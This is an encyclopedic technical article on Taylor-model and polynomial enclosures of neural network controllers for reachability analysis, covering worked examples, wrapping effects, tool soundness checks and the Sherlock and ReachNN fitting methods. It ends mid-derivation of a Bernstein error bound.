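# Taylor-model and polynomial enclosures of neural network controllers in reachability analysis

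## Why a range of control inputs is not enough

Taylor-model and polynomial enclosures are used to prove facts about a physical system that a neural network controls, for example that a robot reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle. They are part of reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can enter from a given set of starting states. Engineers often obtain neural controllers by reinforcement learning or by training a network to imitate an existing controller, but such training does not guarantee that the resulting system behaves correctly, as Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan observed in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (2019). Simulation tries only finitely many of the infinitely many starting states, so it can find errors but cannot give a formal guarantee, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard explain in *Set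 Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021).

Polynomial methods replace the network with a polynomial and a proven bound on the polynomial's error. A simpler approach is to compute the smallest and largest control inputs the network can produce, then analyse the physical system for every input in between. This is correct and usually takes little computation, but it is often too coarse to prove anything because of the feedback between the controller and the system it controls.

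### The closed loop

The physical system under control is the plant. A differential equation x' = f(x, u) describes it, where x is the list of state variables (positions, speeds, angles), u is the control input and x' is the rate at which the state changes. A standard test case is TORA, a cart on a spring that carries a rotating weight. It has four state variables and one input:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), x₃' = x₄, x₄' = u.

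The first two variables are the cart's position and speed, and the last two are the weight's angle and angular velocity. The controller affects the cart only indirectly, by speeding up or slowing down the weight's rotation.

*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system in which the network κ receives the state x(iδ) at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, where δ is the control step, and computes the input u = κ(x(iδ)). The plant then follows x' = f(x, u), with u held constant until the next reading. Huang and colleagues also require f to be Lipschitz continuous in x, meaning that its output changes at a limited rate as x changes. This ensures that each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

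Holding the input constant between controller updates can decide whether a controller meets its specification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual friendly competition between verification tools. One problem requires a controller to keep a pendulum's angle between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards. Three tools proved that the controller does this when the input is held constant over each control step of 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, under which the same controller fails. In a simulated run, the pendulum reaches the required range too late.

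### Inside the network

A feedforward network consists of layers of neurons, and information passes through the layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function σ to the result:

output = σ(c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ + b).

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Three activation functions account for most controllers in this field:

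- ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which is zero for negative z and has a kink at z = 0;
- sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1;
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)), a similar curve between −1 and 1.

For all three, the slope between any two points of the curve is at least 0 and at most 1, a property that Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) use in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*. A network built from them therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast its output can change. The kink in ReLU causes trouble later on because ReLU has no derivative there, and so no Taylor expansion.

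Controllers in this literature are small by machine learning standards. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no network in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers (the layers before the output).

### Reachable sets and verdicts

Reachability analysis begins with an initial set X₀, usually a box that gives a range for each state variable. The box may represent measurement error or all the situations in which the system could start. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at that time after starting in X₀. A safety specification requires the reachable set to avoid an unsafe set at all times up to a time limit. A goal specification requires the whole reachable set to lie inside a target set at a certain time. For TORA with a ReLU controller, the competition's specification is that all four variables remain between −2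 and 2 for 20 seconds.

No algorithm can settle all such questions exactly. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a plant whose next state is simply the control input. Their proof constructs a ReLU network that simulates a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose program can raise a counter, lower it, or test it for zero. The network receives the current line of the program and the two counter values and outputs the next line and the new values, so the loop executes one instruction per control step. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a particular state is then the same as deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is enough, with a single starting state.

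The construction relies on an unlimited number of control steps, whereas practical tools stop at a fixed time. A time limit makes exact answers possible for some plants, but they still take a lot of computation, since analyzing even a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete when linear constraints define the input and output sets. Nonlinear plants add another difficulty because the function that maps a starting state to the state at time t often has no closed formula, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *POLAR-Express* (2023).

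Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set that provably contains the reachable set and may be larger. A method is sound if its enclosures always contain the reachable set. Xie and Alanwar (2026) use induction to show that soundness carries over from one control step to the next in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. Let Φ be the map from the state at one reading to the state at the next, Rₖ the true reachable set after k steps and Eₖ its enclosure. If Eₖ contains Rₖ, and the method computes an Eₖ₊₁ that contains Φ(Eₖ), then Eₖ₊₁ also contains Φ(Rₖ), which is Rₖ₊₁. Looseness arises because each step starts from the whole of Eₖ, including states that the system can never enter, and must enclose their successors too.

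If the enclosure avoids the unsafe set, so does the reachable set, and the tool can return "proven". Otherwise it returns "unknown". Xie and Alanwar stress that "unknown" carries no information, because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures. Showing that a system is unsafe requires a starting state whose trajectory breaks the specification. The tool CORA looks for one by random simulation and then rigorously encloses that single run, since a numerical simulation is not a proof.

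Sasaki and colleagues report competition results in which a safe system received an "unknown" verdict. CORA returned this verdict after about 6 seconds on a double pendulum with the less robust of two controllers. CROWN-Reach proved the same specification in 67 seconds by splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in about 14 minutes with 72 pieces. A spacecraft-docking problem remains open. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows rapidly, and JuliaReach succeeds only when the range of initial velocities is halved.

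Even a "proven" result applies to the model. It holds for the real machine only if the model covers everything the machine can do, a condition that Althoff and colleagues discuss as conformance checking.

### A controller that ranges turn against its plant

Suppose a plant has a single state x whose next value is x + u, and a controller computes u = −0.5x. The controller halves the state in every control step. Initially, x can be anywhere in [−1, 1].

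The control input then lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This range is exact, so a better analysis of the controller could not narrow it. Adding it to the state's range puts the next state in [−1.5, 1.5], which is wider than the initial set. Substituting the controller's formula before computing any ranges gives x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which puts the next state in [−0.5, 0.5].

The surplus comes from pairs of state and input that never occur together. To reach 1.5, the plant would have to be at x = 1 and receive the input 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = −1. The state and the input are linked because both depend on the same initial state. This link is called a dependency, and storing each quantity as a range discards it. Jafarpour and colleagues describe the effect as treating the controller as an adversary that can choose the worst input in its range at every state. *Neural Network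 Verification in Control* (2021) likewise notes that, outside pathological cases, a real controller would not apply both extremes at every state.

Repeating the calculation gives the second and third columns below. In the last column, the analyst is assumed to know the controller only to within ±0.05.

| Control steps | Ranges only | Dependency kept | Dependency kept, controller known to ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
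| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.55, 0.55] |
| 2 | [−2.25, 2.25] | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−0.375, 0.375] |
| 3 | [−3.375, 3.375] | [−0.125, 0.125] | [−0.3625, 0.3625] |

All three columns are sound. With ranges only, the width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, while the true width halves. The enclosure is therefore 27 times too wide after three steps and about 3.5 billion times too wide after twenty. If the specification required x to stay between −2 and 2, the range method would return "unknown" from the second step on, even though the system moves steadily towards zero. Starting from a smaller set delays the growth but does not change the factor.

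The last column is closest to what polynomial methods do in practice. They store the state as a polynomial in the initial value x₀ plus an error interval, the remainder. After one step the state is 0.5x₀ + [−0.05, 0.05]. The controller's next output is −0.5 times that expression plus a new error of up to 0.05, or −0.25x₀ + [−0.075, 0.075]. Adding state and input gives 0.25x₀ + [−0.125, 0.125]. The polynomial parts partly cancel, as they should, but the remainders add up because a remainder is only a range and carries no information about its dependencies. In the fourth step the enclosure starts to widen again, to about [−0.47, 0.47]. Keeping the dependency on x₀ in the polynomial thus confines the problem to a small remainder, whose size determines how many steps the analysis can cover before the enclosure becomes too wide to be useful.

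### The same failure on a real benchmark

Dutta and colleagues ran both approaches on TORA with a ReLU controller of 300 neurons, a control step of one second and an initial set only 0.01 wide in each variable. For the range approach, they combined two tools: Flow\*, which encloses the solutions of differential equations, and Sherlock, which computes a network's output range by optimisation. The enclosure became unusable after 2 control steps. When they replaced the output range with a polynomial with an error interval, the analysis continued past 20 steps and the enclosure stayed tight.

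Poor ranges are an unlikely explanation, since Huang and colleagues describe Sherlock's optimisation method as giving the exact output interval of a ReLU network. Dutta and colleagues blame the wrapping effect, which is the growth caused by repeatedly enclosing a rotated or sheared set in an axis-aligned box. TORA's cart oscillates, which rotates the set of positions and speeds, so both mechanisms are probably at work, and the experiment does not separate them. Dutta and colleagues also assembled the baseline they compared with their own method. Still, they report that the range approach gave very inaccurate results on every benchmark they evaluated.

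Wang and colleagues note that a range method can combine existing tools for the plant and the network, that its correctness follows easily from the correctness of those tools, and that it often does well on simple problems. It breaks down when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. Methods that enclose the network's function need more computation because they have to carry polynomials in many variables.

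The border between the two families is not sharp. Jafarpour and colleagues count JuliaReach among the methods that enclose functions, while Wang and colleagues place it with the range methods. JuliaReach uses Taylor models (polynomial-plus-interval enclosures standard for differential equations) for the plant and zonotopes, another kind of set, for the network. How much dependency it preserves therefore depends on how it converts between the two at each step.

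### Enclosing the function

A range enclosure of the network κ over a set X consists of two numbers for each output, with κ(x) between them for every x in X. A function enclosure consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that

κ(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in X.

A range is the special case in which p is a constant. Bounding the output below and above by linear functions of the state is enough to capture the cancellation in the example. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) work mainly with linear dependencies, which they carry between plant and network without reducing them to intervals. Higher-degree polynomials can also follow the curvature of κ, which matters more as X gets wider.

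There are two main ways to construct such a polynomial. The first treats the whole network as one function. It evaluates the network at a number of states in X, constructs a polynomial from the values, and then bounds the gap between polynomial and network over all of X. Dutta and colleagues construct the polynomial by regression, and Huang and colleagues use Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values on an evenly spaced grid. Neither construction uses the network's internal structure, though that structure may help in bounding the error. Wang and colleagues object that having to sample the input space limits this approach to a few dimensions. That seems too strong for the regression method, whose benchmarks had up to 17 state variables, but it fits grid-based methods, where each additional input multiplies the number of points.

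The second route goes through the network layer by layer. It starts from a polynomial enclosure of the state, applies the first layer's weights, replaces each activation function with a one-variable polynomial and an error bound, and passes the results to the next layer. Each polynomial approximation involves only one variable, however many inputs the network has, but every layer adds its own error and transforms the errors from earlier layers. (An earlier tool, Verisig, instead rewrote sigmoid and tanh networks as hybrid systems, which mix differential equations with discrete jumps.) *POLAR* (2021) points out that the standard form of the layer-by-layer approach cannot handle activation functions that are not differentiable everywhere, such as ReLU, and that its remainders can grow explosively through the network.

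## Taylor models and how they enclose the plant's motion

A polynomial that encloses the controller is useful only if the analysis of the plant can propagate it. Taylor models allow this because they describe both states and control inputs as a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval. Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and their group at Michigan State University developed them in the 1990s, and Berz and Makino applied them to differential equations in *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods on High-Order Taylor Models* (1998). According to Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), mixtures of symbolic and interval computation had existed under various names since the 1980s. Their paper, *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, compares the method with older interval methods.

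### Arithmetic with polynomials and error intervals

A Taylor model of a function f on a box D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval, such that f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D. For a smooth function, p is usually the Taylor polynomial around the middle of D, and I comes from the remainder bound in Taylor's theorem. On [−1, 1], the order-2 model of e^x is 1 + x + x²/2 with remainder [−0.454, 0.454]. Raising the order to 4 cuts the remainder to about ±0.023. Shrinking the domain to [−0.693, 0.693] cuts the order-2 remainder to ±0.112.

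In a Taylor model, p can be any polynomial with a proven error interval, including one fitted to a neural network. Despite the name, p need not come from a Taylor expansion, as Bünger (2017) notes in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*.

The rules of calculation require a bound on the range of a polynomial p. Let B(p) be an interval that contains all values of p on D.

- **Sum:** (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).
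- **Product of order k:** (p₁p₂ − r, B(p₁)·I₂ + I₁·B(p₂) + I₁·I₂ + B(r)), where r collects all terms of p₁p₂ of degree above k.
- **Composition g(f(x)):** take a Taylor model of g, substitute the model of f for its variable using the two rules above, and add the remainder of g.

As an example of the product rule, take the order-1 model 1 + x + [−0.1, 0.1] on x ∈ [−1, 1] and square it. The polynomial part becomes 1 + 2x + x². Order 1 has no room for x², so the rule drops it and adds its range, [0, 1], to the remainder. The old remainders contribute the rest. Since 1 + x ranges over [0, 2], each of the two cross terms is [0, 2]·[−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.2, 0.2], and the product of the two remainders is [−0.01, 0.01]. Together they give [−0.41, 0.41]. The result is

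1 + 2x + [−0.41, 1.41].

Most of the new width, 1 of the total 1.82, comes from truncating x². An order-2 model would have kept that term and had a remainder of only [−0.41, 0.41]. The upper end of the order-1 remainder, 1.41, is exact, since x = 1 with an error of 0.1 attains it. The lower end, −0.41, is lower than the true minimum of −0.2 because the rule adds the lowest value of x², which occurs at x = 0, to the lowest value of the cross terms, which occurs at x = 1.

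Truncation is still necessary because the number of polynomial terms grows quickly. A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have up to (n + k)!/(n! k!) terms. For TORA, with four initial-state variables plus time, that is up to 252 terms per state variable at order 5. The tool Ariadne also moves terms with small coefficients into the error bound, and *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) attributes the efficiency of Taylor models to this step.

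The bound B(p) can be loose. Chen (2015) gives the example x − x² on [−1, 1] in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*. Its exact range is [−2, 0.25], but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 1], or [−2, 2] if the formula is written as x(1 − x). Cutting the domain into smaller boxes tightens the bound, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

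Composing Taylor models of g and f is sound only if the model of g is valid on the whole range of f. Neher and colleagues give an example that violates this condition. They compose a model of e^x on [−0.693, 0.693] with a model of cos x and obtain the interval [2.339, 2.662] at x = 0. This interval excludes the true value, e^(cos 0) = e ≈ 2.718, because cos 0 = 1 lies outside the domain of the exponential's model. Recomputing that model on [−1, 1] raises its remainder from ±0.112 to ±0.454 and makes the composition sound.

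### From one time step to a flowpipe

A solver for the plant advances in short time steps. In each step, it looks for a Taylor model whose variables are the initial state and the time t since the start of the step. The construction rests on rewriting the equation x' = f(x) with starting value z as

x(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The right-hand side is the Picard operator. It turns any candidate function x into another function and leaves only the true solution unchanged. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) work through the small example x' = x², with z anywhere in [1, 1.25] and a time step of 1/8.

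To find the polynomial, the solver starts with the constant guess x(t) = z and applies the operator. The integral of z² is z²t, so the new guess is z + z²t. A second round would give z + z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3. Each round corrects the coefficient of one more power of t, and the solver drops terms above the chosen order. This example stops after one round.

**Guessing a remainder.** Suppose, without justification for now, that the error e(t) of the polynomial z + z²t stays within I = [−0.125, 0.125].

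To validate the guessed interval I, we substitute z + z²t + e into the operator, where e can be anywhere in I. Squaring gives (z + z²t)² plus the error terms 2(z + z²t)e + e². Since z + z²t lies between 1 and 1.5, the error terms lie in [−0.375, 0.391]. Integrating them over at most 1/8 of a time unit gives a value in [−0.047, 0.049]. Integrating (z + z²t)² reproduces the polynomial's z²t term and adds two higher-order terms that total at most 0.033. The operator's output therefore differs from z + z²t by an amount in [−0.047, 0.082], which lies inside I.

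This containment proves that the guessed remainder is valid. The operator maps every function in the guessed band back into the band, so by Schauder's fixed-point theorem the band contains a function that the operator leaves unchanged, and only the true solution has that property. The narrower interval [−0.047, 0.082] is then also a valid remainder, and applying the operator again tightens it to about [−0.018, 0.064]. The actual error never exceeds 0.037.

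A guess that is too small fails the test, and the solver tries a larger one. If none works, the solver has to shorten the time step or raise the order. Sometimes no guess can work. For example, the solution of x' = x² that starts at 1.25 goes to infinity at t = 0.8, so a step of that length has no finite enclosure.

Substituting the step length for t gives a Taylor model in the initial-state variables alone. This model encloses the states at the end of the step and serves as the initial set for the next one. The models that keep t as a variable enclose the states throughout each step. Their sequence is the flowpipe, which the tool checks against the unsafe set.

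Neher and colleagues carry out two steps for a plant with two states, u' = v and v' = u². They write the initial states as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, with a and b in [−0.05, 0.05]. After one step of 0.1, the first state is

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079].

The formula for v also contains 0.1a², so the enclosure can bend along with the true set, which boxes and other convex shapes cannot do. This makes a clear difference over longer times. AWA, a solver that uses boxes in rotated coordinates, aborted on this problem at t = 3.75, while Berz and Makino's COSY Infinity was still producing useful enclosures at t = 6. But the width of u's remainder grew from 0.00013 to 0.00028 in the second step.

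### Adding the controller

The network's output stays constant during a control step, so the solver can treat u as an additional state with the equation u' = 0. TORA then has five equations instead of four. The initial value of u is the Taylor model of the network's output. *POLAR* uses this scheme and divides each control step into several shorter time steps. At the start of the next control step, the tool passes the current Taylor model of the state through the network and resets u to the result.

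What preserves the dependency is that the models of x and u share the same variables, those of the initial state x₀. The halving controller from the previous section shows the effect. A plant x' = u with a control step of one second moves from x to x + u. Let the network's model be u = −0.5x₀ + [−0.05, 0.05]. The Picard operator then gives

x(t) = x₀ + t·u = (1 − 0.5t)x₀ + t·[−0.05, 0.05],

and at t = 1 the state is 0.5x₀ + [−0.05, 0.05], as before. The cancellation happens in the coefficients of x₀, so storing u as a polynomial in a fresh variable would lose it just as a range does.

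### The wrapping effect

Even without a controller, an enclosure can grow when the true set does not. Consider the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and a plant that rotates it by 45 degrees per time step. After one step the true set is a diamond with corners at distance √2 from the centre. An analysis that stores only axis-aligned boxes must enclose it in [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2], which has twice the diamond's area. The second step rotates this box, whose corners are at distance 2 from the centre, so the next enclosure is [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The true set is now the original square again, so the enclosure is twice as wide as it should be. After a full turn it is 16 times as wide as it should be.

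Shorter steps make the enclosure wider. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) states that a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Over a quarter turn, two steps of 45 degrees double the width, while very many small steps multiply it by close to 4.8. A full turn in small steps multiplies it by more than 500.

A Taylor model avoids this for the initial set. It describes the square as (a, b) with a and b in [−1, 1], the diamond as ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), and the set after the second rotation as (−b, a). All three descriptions are exact. But the remainder is still a box, which the plain method rotates and re-encloses at every step. Neher and colleagues tested this on a rotating system with three states, each initially within 0.001 of 1. By time 100, after about 16 turns, the plain Taylor model method could only enclose the first state in ±7.9 × 10³⁶. The initial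 remainder was zero, so this enormous bound grew from tiny truncation and rounding errors.

### Shrink wrapping and preconditioning

Berz and Makino proposed two remedies. Shrink wrapping removes the remainder by enlarging the polynomial slightly until it covers the same set. In one dimension, x + [−0.1, 0.1] on [−1, 1] becomes 1.1x, which has the same range, [−1.1, 1.1], but can give tighter bounds in later calculations. Bünger compares the squares of the two forms. With this remainder, the square of the first is bounded by [−0.21, 1.21] and the square of the second by [0, 1.21], since the square of a polynomial without a remainder cannot be negative.

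Bünger found counterexamples in several dimensions to Makino and Berz's theorem on the enlargement factor, in which the enlarged polynomial fails to cover the original set. Their version multiplies the polynomial's output by a factor q, which moves every point away from the centre. When the set has a curved boundary, this does not always move the boundary outward by the required amount in each coordinate direction. The counterexamples include polynomials with arbitrarily small curvature. Bünger proves a corrected version that enlarges the polynomial's domain instead, replacing p(x) with p(qx).

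Shrink wrapping also fails when a plant contracts at different speeds in different directions. The set then becomes very thin, and covering a box-shaped remainder requires stretching it by an enormous factor.

Preconditioning handles this case by changing the coordinates. It represents the state as a composition of two Taylor models. The right model converts the original initial-state variables into convenient local coordinates, and the left model describes the plant's motion in those coordinates. The solver integrates only the left model. After each step, the common QR variant does the following:

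1. It splits the linear part of the integrated left model into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular axes of length 1, and a triangular matrix R.
2. It makes Q the linear part of the new left model and moves R, all higher-degree terms and the remainder into the right model.
3. It rescales the coordinates so that the right model's range fits into [−1, 1] in every direction, which keeps the composition valid.

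The axes turn with the set, so in a pure rotation the accumulated remainder stays the same and the solver adds only the new step's error. Because the axes stay perpendicular, they also cannot become nearly parallel. Neher and colleagues compared the three methods on linear plants, again with initial states within 0.001 of 1. The table shows their enclosures of the first state at time 100.

| Plant | Plain Taylor models | With shrink wrapping | With QR preconditioning |
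|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | ±3.7 × 10²² | ±1.5 × 10¹¹¹ | [0.1456, 0.1473] |
| Rotation | ±7.9 × 10³⁶ | [1.4922, 1.4952] | [1.4922, 1.4952] |
| Both | ±9.2 × 10⁴³ | ±1.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | [1.3459, 1.3486] |

Neher and colleagues could not explain why the plain method failed on pure contraction, where even simple interval methods succeed. With preconditioning, the remainder of u in their nonlinear example was almost three times as wide after two steps as with the plain method, and the benefit appeared only after several more steps. The polynomials helped little for linear plants. AWA's QR method gave equally tight results for the rotation in 449 steps, while the Taylor model solver needed 3,546. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) points out that checking a preconditioned flowpipe against a specification also takes extra work, because the tool must first multiply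 out each pair of models.

Another remedy is to use symbolic remainders, which store each error interval together with the matrices applied to it. *POLAR* adapts this method to the layers of a network.

### Software and rounding errors

Flow\*, which Dutta and colleagues used in the TORA experiment, brought Taylor models into wide use in reachability analysis. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2013) introduced it in *Flow\*: An Analyzer for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*. The analyzer adjusts the time step and the order as it runs, and handles hybrid systems, which switch between different equations. Chen reports that its methods efficiently handle some examples with more than ten variables.

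JuliaReach relies on TaylorModels.jl, a Julia library that takes its polynomials from another library, TaylorSeries.jl. The maintainers rebuilt TaylorSeries.jl in May 2026. According to the release note for version 0.22 (*TaylorSeries.jl*, 2026), programs can now work with several sets of polynomial variables and orders in parallel, whereas earlier versions relied on global tables.

Iraky and Sogokon's *TERA* (2026) is a newer framework written in Python. It includes Bünger's corrected form of shrink wrapping. On a biochemical model with seven states, it computed a tight enclosure over 20 time units in 13 seconds. It does not yet support neural controllers, but this is planned.

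All these programs calculate with limited precision, so every operation can introduce a rounding error, which the program can include in the remainder. In an example from Neher and colleagues with four significant digits, the sum of x and 0.3333x is 1.3333x, but the computer can store only 1.333x. On [−1, 1] the lost part is at most 0.0003 in size, so the program adds [−0.0003, 0.0003] to the remainder. It must also round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. COSY Infinity works this way, and TERA uses the GNU MPFR library to control the direction of rounding. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* describes Flow\* as soundly accounting for rounding errors as well.

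Recent checks cast doubt on some implementations. Qian and Platzer wrote a program in the proof language Lean that checks the Picard containment for every time step of a finished computation. Of 17 runs on competition problems, it certified all 8 from Ariadne and rejected all 9 from Flow\* and JuliaReach, most of them at the first step. A rejected enclosure may still contain the true set, since the program checks only the proof that it does.

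Qian and Platzer also found enclosures that are wrong, using the equation x' = x², whose exact solution is known. For x(0) = 1, the solution at t = 1/8 is 8/7, and the upper bound from TaylorModels.jl 0.10.2 was too low by about 0.0000018. Flow\* produced a bound that was too low by about 0.00000013 and reported a specification as safe although a trajectory violates it. Qian and Platzer partly blame intricate floating-point algorithms. But rounding alone is unlikely to be the cause, because double-precision numbers are accurate to about 16 digits and the two computations took only five steps and one step. A flaw in how the programs validate the remainder seems more likely.

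Errors this small would not change a safety verdict that has a comfortable margin, but they are not guaranteed to stay small on other problems. Independent checking is practical at least for plants with polynomial equations and no neural controller, where the Lean program took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes for each run it certified. Its proof format does not yet cover neural controllers.

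## Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

A solver such as Flow\* can carry the controller's output through the plant's equations once that output is expressed as a Taylor model. Two tools from 2019 obtain such a model by fitting one polynomial to the whole network and proving a bound on its error, which is the hard part. Dutta and colleagues extended Sherlock, the range-analysis tool from the TORA experiment, to fit the polynomial by regression and bound the error by optimisation. Huang and colleagues built ReachNN, which uses Bernstein polynomials and bounds the error with the network's Lipschitz constant.

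### Regression on sampled outputs

At the start of each control step, Sherlock takes a box D that contains the current states. It picks sample states x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴷ⁾ in D, evaluates the network κ at each of them, and looks for the polynomial p that minimises

Σᵢ (κ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − p(x⁽ⁱ⁾))².

The polynomial contains every term up to a chosen total degree, which was 2 in all the benchmark tests. Its coefficients enter linearly, so fitting them is an ordinary least-squares problem that standard software solves quickly. Plain least squares often gave large coefficients, which made the error computation slow, so Dutta and colleagues added a penalty on coefficient size (ridge regression). They also fitted the polynomial in stages, first fitting a linear function to the network, then a purely quadratic one to the remaining difference, and so on until the largest remaining difference was within a tolerance.

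For TORA, with each state variable in a range 0.1 wide, the result was

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄

plus ten quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The proven error was ±0.018. The linear part alone varies by 0.43 over this box, so any range enclosure of the network's output has to be about 0.4 wide or wider. The polynomial leaves an interval only 0.036 wide unexplained. The quadratic terms add up to at most about 0.001 here, much less than the error, so a linear fit would have done nearly as well.

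### Bounding the gap by optimisation

A small difference at the samples proves nothing about the states between them. Sherlock has to find the largest and smallest values of κ(x) − p(x) over the whole box. For a ReLU network without the polynomial, this is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron y = max(z, 0) becomes four constraints with an extra variable v that is either 0 or 1:

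y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Mv, y ≤ z + M(1 − v).

Here M is a constant larger than any value |z| can take. Setting v = 1 forces y = z, and setting v = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints describe the neuron exactly.

The polynomial p is not linear, so including it directly in this scheme produces a mixed-integer nonlinear problem, which according to Dutta and colleagues is beyond existing solvers even for tiny networks. They instead replace p with a piecewise linear function g that differs from p by at most a chosen tolerance ε. The algorithm picks a state, takes the tangent plane of p there, and enlarges a box around the state for as long as interval arithmetic can confirm that the tangent plane is within ε of p. It then removes that box from D and repeats the process on the rest.

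For example, the tangent to x² at a point s differs from x² by (x − s)². With ε = 0.01, each tangent stays within the tolerance up to a distance of 0.1 on either side of s, so ten pieces cover [−1, 1]. In several variables the number of pieces can become very large, but a quadratic polynomial is a sum of terms with at most two variables each, and Sherlock approximates these terms separately. For x² + y² on [−1, 1]², splitting the tolerance equally between x² and y² requires 15 pieces for each, or 30 in total, whereas covering both variables at once with square pieces would require 225.

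The solver now maximises and minimises κ(x) − g(x), with one more 0/1 variable for each piece of g. Widening the resulting interval by ε at both ends gives a sound remainder for p, since the gap between κ and p is at most the gap between κ and g plus the gap between g and p. To save time, Sherlock first improves a candidate by following the network's gradient. It calls the integer solver only when this local search can no longer improve the candidate, and the solver then either finds a slightly better point or proves that none exists.

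On ten benchmarks with two to four state variables, the whole analysis took between 6.5 seconds and 18 minutes on a laptop. TORA took 37 seconds for 20 control steps, and the error computation accounted for 80% of that time. The largest error bound in each run ranged from 0.00007 to 0.66. Dutta and colleagues report that the method struggles with large initial sets, which need either a higher-degree polynomial or a larger error interval. It also struggles when trajectories move apart before they converge, because the enclosure can then grow very rapidly even when the polynomial fits well.

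Sherlock's implementation handles only ReLU networks, although piecewise linear approximations could extend it to other activation functions. ReachNN requires only that the network have a finite Lipschitz constant, so it can analyse networks that mix ReLU and tanh neurons.

### Bernstein polynomials in several variables

For a function f on the unit cube [0, 1]ᵐ and a degree dⱼ for each input, the Bernstein polynomial is

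B(x) = Σ f(k₁/d₁, …, kₘ/dₘ) · Πⱼ C(dⱼ, kⱼ) xⱼ^kⱼ (1 − xⱼ)^(dⱼ−kⱼ),

where the sum runs over all whole numbers kⱼ from 0 to dⱼ, and C(d, k) = d!/(k!(d − k)!). The values of f come from a grid with dⱼ + 1 points along input j, so ReachNN does not have to solve any equations to find the coefficients.

The formula has a probabilistic interpretation. If, for each input j, we flip a coin dⱼ times that lands heads with probability xⱼ, the product in the formula is the probability of getting exactly k₁ heads for input 1, k₂ for input 2, and so on. B(x) is therefore the average value of f at a random grid point K = (k₁/d₁, …, kₘ/dₘ) with mean x.

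For example, the network κ(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has two inputs and a single neuron. With degree (1, 1), the grid is the four corners of the unit square. The network outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners, so B(x) = x₁x₂. The largest error is 0.25, at the centre, where the polynomial gives 0.25 and the network gives 0.

Real state ranges are rarely [0, 1]. For a box in which xⱼ runs from lⱼ to uⱼ, ReachNN uses the rescaled variables

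x′ⱼ = (xⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ),

constructs the Bernstein polynomial of the network in these variables, and substitutes the formula for x′ⱼ to get a polynomial P in the original state. The enclosure of the current states is a Taylor model and may have a curved boundary, so ReachNN first puts a box around it. This is sound because a polynomial enclosure that is valid on the box is valid on everything inside it.

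The last step is to compose P(x) + [−ε, ε] with the plant's Taylor model. Suppose that model gives x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b are the initial-state variables, each in [−1, 1]. Substituting into x₁x₂ gives

u = 0.25 + 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.25ab + [−0.25, 0.25].

The control input is now a Taylor model in the same variables as the state, which preserves the dependency between them. Any remainder in x₁ or x₂ passes into u by the product rule for Taylor models.

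### An error bound before any sampling

ReachNN has two ways to find ε. The simpler one uses a known bound for Bernstein polynomials, which follows from the coin-flip interpretation. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of f, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Writing E for the average over the random grid point K,

|B(x) − f(x)| ≤ E|f(K) − f(x)| ≤ L · E‖K − x‖ ≤ L · √(E‖K − x‖²).

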